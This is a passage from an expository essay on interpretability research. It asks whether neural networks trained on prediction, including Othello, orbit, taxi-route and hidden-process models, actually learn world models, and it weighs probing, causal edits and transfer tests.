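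But these statistics are in the training text, not in the input the model receives when someone types "Lyon". To place Lyon near Geneva, the model must have extracted the relationship during training and stored it in its weights. Under a strict reading of the definition, the map may therefore count as learned. The objection still matters because it shows that a model could acquire such a map from word co-occurrence alone, without more elaborate reasoning about places.

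The map is also less clearly emergent than in Othello. After "Lyon", the model outputs probabilities for the next word, and "France" is presumably among the more likely words. A linear probe of those probabilities might also recover rough coordinates.

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that successful probes don't show that the model uses the coordinates. They also found individual neurons whose weights lined up with the probes' directions, which suggests that parts of the network read or write this information. An edit like those in the Othello experiments would be better evidence. If a researcher moved Lyon's decoded position to Poland, the model should give wrong answers about which countries are near Lyon, but its answers about the city's population should stay the same.

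### Causal tests that are too easy to pass

An edit can produce the predicted effect even if the network doesn't normally use the states that the researcher changed. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described how this happens in 2023. Suppose that a network has three internal numbers. Both a and c copy the input, while b is always zero. Its output is

output = 2b + c

so nothing uses a. When the input is 3, the output is 3.

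A researcher thinks that the sum a + b represents the input. To change this sum from 3 to 7, she adds 2 to a and 2 to b. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, as if the input had been 7. Her hypothesis passes the test, but in normal operation the output depends only on c. Her edit changed one number that carries information about the input but doesn't affect the output, and another that can affect the output but normally carries no information.

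Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that some sensible explanations would also count as illusions by Makelov and colleagues' criterion. Even so, the example shows that a successful edit doesn't identify the route that information normally takes.

The risk is greatest when researchers choose what to edit by searching for changes that produce the desired output. The Othello researchers fitted their probes only to boards. In the example, nothing in that fitting would lead a probe to include b, because b never varies. The probe might rely on a, but editing a would leave the output unchanged. The large effects of the Othello edits are therefore hard to explain this way.

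In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result about a method in which researchers propose an algorithm and look for a map between its variables and a network's internal states. For Othello, one variable might be the owner of D5. The researchers use the map to swap a variable's value between two runs of the network, then check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues showed that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can pass this test for any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be.

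This is possible because a network's internal state usually identifies its input. A sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from that state, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and return an internal state that leads to that output. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network. In one experiment, the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Sutter and colleagues achieved a perfect score with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task at all.

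Researchers usually allow only linear maps, because with no limit on the map they could "find" a board even in an untrained network. But with the labels black and white, a strict linear rule would have led them to miss the board in the Othello network. There is no general principle for how complicated a map may be. The Othello result is convincing mainly because probes fitted to the discs correctly predicted how edits would affect the moves.

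In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed criteria that connect such experiments to the older debate about representation. On her account, part of a language model represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the part can misrepresent the property. Researchers can test for information with a probe, and for use by removing the information and checking whether performance drops. To test for misrepresentation, they can edit the state so that the probe's output is false, then check whether the model behaves as though it were true.

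The edited Othello boards meet the last of these criteria, but the researchers created those errors themselves. The network trained on championship games also makes errors without intervention, as about one in twenty of its predictions is illegal. A researcher could decode the board for each illegal prediction and check whether the move would have been legal on that board. If it usually would have been, the network's illegal predictions would come from mistakes about the discs. If not, the decoded board would not explain the errors, which are the cases where misrepresentation should matter most.

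## Networks that predict orbits, routes and hidden states

An illegal Othello move shows that something in the network went wrong. But when nearly all of a network's predictions are right, we can't tell from them whether it has the right model, because different models can give the same predictions. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Astronomers could use this to predict where a planet would be without knowing what moved it. Isaac Newton's law of gravity later gave the same ellipses, and also the force on a planet at every moment.

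### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits, as Kepler did, has also learned the laws that explain them, as Newton did. They simulated solar systems with one to ten planets, with orbits shaped like those of known planets around other stars. They recorded each planet's x and y coordinates every week in half the systems and every six months in the rest. They then divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million of these systems to predict the next bin.

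In new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Guessing that a planet will stay where it is works fairly well one step ahead, but the network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict this force, which means that they continued its training on a small new task. They supplied the true forces at 1% of the positions in our own solar system, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor.

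They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of other systems. To find the law its answers followed, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of answers and never recovered Newton's law. One sample gave F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. As a control, they made predictions by looking up the two training examples with the most similar masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from those predictions all five times.

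Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the five samples were random draws from one network's answers to one set of test systems. If the network had applied a single wrong law, the search should have found roughly the same formula each time. It's more likely that no short formula fits the answers, and that the search, which always returns a formula, fitted chance features of each sample. The result is still evidence that the network doesn't use Newton's law, but not that it uses five other laws.

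A planet's path alone doesn't reveal the force on it, because a planet twice as heavy feels twice the force and moves in almost the same way. Another possible objection is therefore that the task was impossible, but the experiments largely allow for this. In our solar system, the researchers removed the effect of mass by scaling each planet's forces so that the largest was 1. In the larger experiment, they gave the network two true forces from every test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both bodies does reveal their masses, and its answers gave the equally wrong F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

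### The inductive bias test

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on Newton's variables, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test based on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to fill the gaps in its data in one way rather than another. If a network has a certain model of the world, a few examples of a new task should lead it to extrapolate as if the answers depended on that model's variables.

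The simplest version uses an agent that walks along a row of five positions, starting at position 1. The network receives only the agent's moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both lead to position 2, so they should count as the same situation. An experimenter tosses a coin to label each position 0 or 1, fine-tunes a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences, and asks it to label others. She repeats this with fresh labels and fresh copies, 100 times in all, then calculates

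respect = P(same label given same position)

distinction = 1 − P(same label given different positions)

A network that always answered 0 would get a perfect score for respect but a low one for distinction. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on such walks predicted legal moves every time but scored only 0.48 for respect and 0.68 for distinction. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state after each move, did better, and one type scored 0.78 and 0.92.

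Planets' positions and velocities vary continuously, so the orbit test measures distances between answers. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the network, each on 100 values of a different random linear function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. For two inputs x and x′, they calculated

predictability(x, x′) = −average of [f(x) − f(x′)]²

where f(x) is a copy's answer for x and the average is over all the copies. They compared this with the same figure for an oracle that had the true state. The two should match if the network extrapolates from Newton's variables. They did not. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

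Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. To see whether the scores matter in practice, they fine-tuned the same networks on three questions about the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more along the edges. The table compares a transformer first trained on Othello moves with one that started the new tasks with random weights.

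| Starting point | Respect | Distinction | Colour | Halves | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% | 85.5% | 96.7% |
| Trained on moves | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% | 96.5% | 99.6% |

Training on moves lowered the distinction score but greatly improved accuracy on the new questions. Something in the network therefore transferred to those questions, although the score barely reflected it.

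Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores transfer better. They combine the two scores as respect / (1 − distinction) and give its correlation with accuracy on the three questions as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but they omit the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with better combined scores tended to do worse. Much of this negative correlation comes from one untrained network, whose distinction score of 0.99 gives it a combined score of about 23, while no other network scores above 5. These correlations don't support the claim that the test predicts transfer.

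Further evidence suggests that Othello networks tend to confuse boards that allow the same moves. The transformer distinguished such boards less well (0.46) than boards that allow different moves (0.63). When the researchers fine-tuned a network to report the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the board it reported still allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

### From ellipses to forces

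*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits partly to the 7,000 bins. Each bin begins as a list of random numbers, so the network has to learn which bins are next to each other. In the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map can't compute distances, or therefore the force. But the network predicted positions so well that it must have located the planets somehow, perhaps in a form that a linear probe misses.

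They trained new transformers on single planets circling a fixed sun, using exact coordinates instead of bins. During training they added noise to the past positions so that the network would learn to recover from its own small errors. A network that could look back over 100 positions held the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). A network that could see only the last two positions scored about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

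Two positions are enough because Newton's law determines the acceleration from the present position. For a short interval h,

r(t + h) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − h) + h² × acceleration

This also makes the force easy to decode. If we rearrange the equation, the acceleration is approximately

[r(t + h) − 2r(t) + r(t − h)] / h²

which is a weighted sum of the two inputs and the correct prediction. Take a circular orbit of radius 1, sampled every 0.2 units of time as in the simulations. Successive x coordinates of 0.98007, 1 and 0.98007 give an acceleration of about −0.997, and the true value is −1. Every sun in these simulations has the same mass, so the acceleration gives the force. A linear probe should therefore find the force in almost any network that predicts accurately from two positions and still holds both, just as a decoder could find the velocity of a weight on a spring from two readings.

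The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian one, because fitting an ellipse to 100 noisy positions averages out much of the noise, while step-by-step calculation lets errors build up. If accuracy were the criterion, we would therefore pick the network with the less Newtonian states. Liu and colleagues suspect that a Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training, but they call this speculation and acknowledge that their evidence comes from probes. Fine-tuning both networks on a new physical task would test their suspicion.

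*The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) gives a further reason not to rely on probes. Liao and Cao trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state from its angle and speed, and a linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy perfectly. But replacing the energy component of the network's internal state with its value from another moment changed the prediction no more than a similar change in a random direction did. The next state depends only on the angle and speed, so the network can predict it without using the energy. Results were similar for an electrical circuit, a wave and a planet's orbit.

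Liao and Cao also trained a new readout on the same internal states to report how high the pendulum would swing. Replacing the energy component changed this readout's answers as expected. They conclude that the objective determines whether a network uses a quantity. This result is less surprising than their first, since they had trained the readout to extract this information. They also point out that replacing one component may leave other copies of the energy in place, so their method can underestimate how much a network uses it.

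A quantity that makes no difference to a single prediction may matter over a long run, in which each prediction becomes the next input. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) concerns such runs. According to its title, the predictions improve when researchers restore a conserved quantity that the network has failed to preserve. In such a case, the network's states contain a physical constraint that its predictions don't obey.

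### Routes through Manhattan

A year before the orbit study, Vafa, Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in networks trained on taxi routes, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a list of directions such as "east, north". Some networks learned from shortest routes, others from slightly varied ones, and others from random walks.

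The networks chose legal next turns nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Their internal states also seemed to encode the taxi's current location. A network would have recovered the street map exactly if its next turns were right after every possible history, but its map can be far from accurate even when its turns are nearly always right.

Vafa and colleagues show this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

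They therefore devised two tests of what a network predicts further ahead. One checks whether the network treats equivalent histories alike. In a town with a regular grid, "east, north" and "north, east" lead to the same corner, so the same routes should be possible afterwards. If the network allows a continuation after one history and rejects it after the other, it has made an error.

The other test checks whether the network tells different places apart. For example, a taxi might be able to go north from either of two corners, but then turn west only if it started from the first. Telling these corners apart requires looking two turns ahead. For each pair of places, the researchers list the shortest continuations that are possible from one and impossible from the other. Recall is the share of these that the network also allows from the first place and rejects from the second. Precision is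 the share of the network's own distinguishing continuations that actually distinguish the places. The random Connect 4 program has a recall of zero.

The taxi networks did badly on these tests. The researchers reconstructed the street map that best fitted one network's routes, and it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Forced detours also made the networks' route-finding break down. A driver with an accurate map can plan a new route after a detour, but a network that has mostly learned which turns tend to follow which may be unable to do so when the preceding turns are unusual.

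### Beliefs about a hidden process

A taxi's directions determine where it is, but in many processes the past leaves the present state uncertain. The best a predictor can do then is track how probable each state is. Shai, Marzen and colleagues found these probabilities in networks trained only to predict the next symbol (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024).

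Suppose a machine has two hidden settings. In setting 1 it prints A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and in setting 2 it does the reverse. After each letter, there is a 10% chance that the setting changes. An observer who sees only the letters starts by giving each setting a probability of 0.5. If the first letter is A, Bayes' rule gives

P(setting 1 given A) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

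The setting may then change, so the probability that the next letter comes from setting 1 is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

This is her new belief state. If the second letter is also A, her probability rises to about 0.84, and if it is B, it falls to about 0.43. If she had seen B and then A, it would be 0.57, so counting letters is not enough. An observer who treated "AB" and "BA" alike would give the next letter a 50% chance of being A, when the correct probability is 46% after "AB" and 54% after "BA".

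Two belief states can agree about the next symbol and differ only about later ones. One process that Shai and colleagues describe prints 0, then 1, then the result of a coin toss, and repeats. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point and sees "0, 1" knows that the coin toss comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. If she sees "1, 0", either digit could have been the coin toss, and the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 1/4 probability of being 0 in the second. An observer who merged the two states would lose information she needs to predict that later digit.

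Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states. If we plot an ideal observer's beliefs about the current state as points in a triangle, they form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the network's last layer to these beliefs, and the map's output showed the fractal. It also appeared when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so it wasn't built into the network's design. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

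A second process prints two coin tosses, followed by 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same odds for the next symbol, but the network still distinguished them. Distances between beliefs decoded from the network matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. The result is stronger because a transformer has access to all the earlier symbols and could in principle work out each prediction afresh.

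Like Friston's patterns in the soup, the decoded beliefs depend on a map that researchers fitted, but here one map works for every input, including those they didn't use to fit it. This shows that the network holds the information an ideal observer would need. To show that it uses this information, someone would have to change a decoded belief and check whether the network's predictions match what Bayes' rule gives for the new value.

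The final layer of the second network did not contain the full set of beliefs, which the researchers could recover only by combining all the layers. Distinctions that no longer matter for the next symbol can disappear before the output. The Othello networks may have done something similar, since they tended to merge boards with the same legal moves. A new task that relies on the last layer would then start without those distinctions, even if earlier layers still contain them.

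Shai and colleagues distinguish learning the rules of a process from inferring its present state, both of which a predictor has to do. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) applies a similar distinction to networks that generate video. Given two seconds of history, five of the six pretrained networks it describes reproduced every level of physical law tested, including an effect that barely appeared in their training data. A network that has learned the right law will still produce the wrong motion if it starts from the wrong positions and speeds, so an unrealistic video doesn't prove that the network failed to learn the law.

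### Prediction, information and transfer

These studies concern three different claims about a network: that it predicts well, that its internal states hold enough information to do so, and that it has a model it can apply to new tasks. The orbit transformer predicts very well, but when Vafa and colleagues gave it a new task, it did not behave as if it had Newton's model. Shai and colleagues' networks clearly hold the information, but decoding it does not show whether they can apply it to new tasks. A causal role in the original task does not guarantee transfer either. Editing the decoded board changes an Othello network's moves, so a board can meet the previous section's definition of a world model and still have little influence on how the network learns something else.

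Networks seem to handle unfamiliar data better when they use the relevant quantity. Liao and Cao compared networks from which a probe could recover that quantity perfectly. The networks' accuracy on unfamiliar data differed by as much as a factor of seven, and it had a correlation of 0.97 with a measure of how much each network used the quantity. How closely a network predicts familiar data is a poorer guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar data. In the video study, two networks trained from scratch fitted the familiar data more closely than the pretrained ones but failed on unfamiliar poses and scenes that the pretrained ones could handle.

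A network that fails to transfer may still have a model, because fine-tuning changes the network's weights to reduce its errors on a few examples, and those changes need not use a model that is already there. For example, in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a transformer on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two cities or deciding whether two lines between cities cross. The network received only code numbers for the cities, but a map of the world emerged in its internal states.

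Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on questions about them. After training on questions about angles, the network could also use the new cities in the other six tasks, but after training on questions about distances, it could answer only distance questions about them. Combining distance questions with another task gave worse results than training on that task alone. In the runs that included distances, a probe fitted to the original cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as in the other runs. Yet a network trained on the invented cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others. The original map was the same in every fine-tuning run, so whether the new cities were added to it depended on how Park introduced them.

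This is a serious objection to reading the orbit results as proof that the network has no Newtonian model. Vafa and colleagues have a partial answer: they define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, so how it adapts is part of what they are testing. That is the right test for someone who wants to use the network on new problems, but it is less helpful for finding out what the network already contains. When they varied the fine-tuning in Othello, the transformer's scores changed only modestly between 10 and 500 training steps, but going from 10 examples to 500 raised its distinction score from 0.36 to 0.85 and lowered its respect score from 0.86 to 0.58. Scores that depend so much on the number of examples can't measure the original network alone.

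They also tested three large language models from 2025 without changing their weights. They gave the models a planet's positions at 450 moments, with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing numbers. Most of the answers were poor, although the models' training text would have included Newton's law. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and a physics student who knew the law might also fail to recognise it in ten unlabelled numbers. The result therefore shows only that the models did not apply the law when they were not told what the numbers were.

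The orbit network was trained only to predict positions, which may matter more than the method of adaptation. The theorem about general agents requires success at many goals, and the result that Zhang and colleagues proved also depends on having many tasks. This fits Park's results, in which a network could not learn the line-crossing task alone but learned it when he paired it with any of the other tasks. His networks trained on two or three tasks also developed internal maps more similar to one another than those of networks trained on one task, even when they had no tasks in common.

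An orbit network trained to predict forces, energies and collisions as well as positions would be a better candidate for having learned Newton's model. Researchers could test this by leaving one physical quantity out of the training and then teaching it to the network in several ways, for example by fine-tuning the whole network, training a small readout on its middle layers, or giving it examples without changing its weights. If any of these methods worked from a handful of examples and failed on an untrained copy, the trained network must already have contained something it could reuse. If they all failed, the choice of method would be a much less likely explanation.
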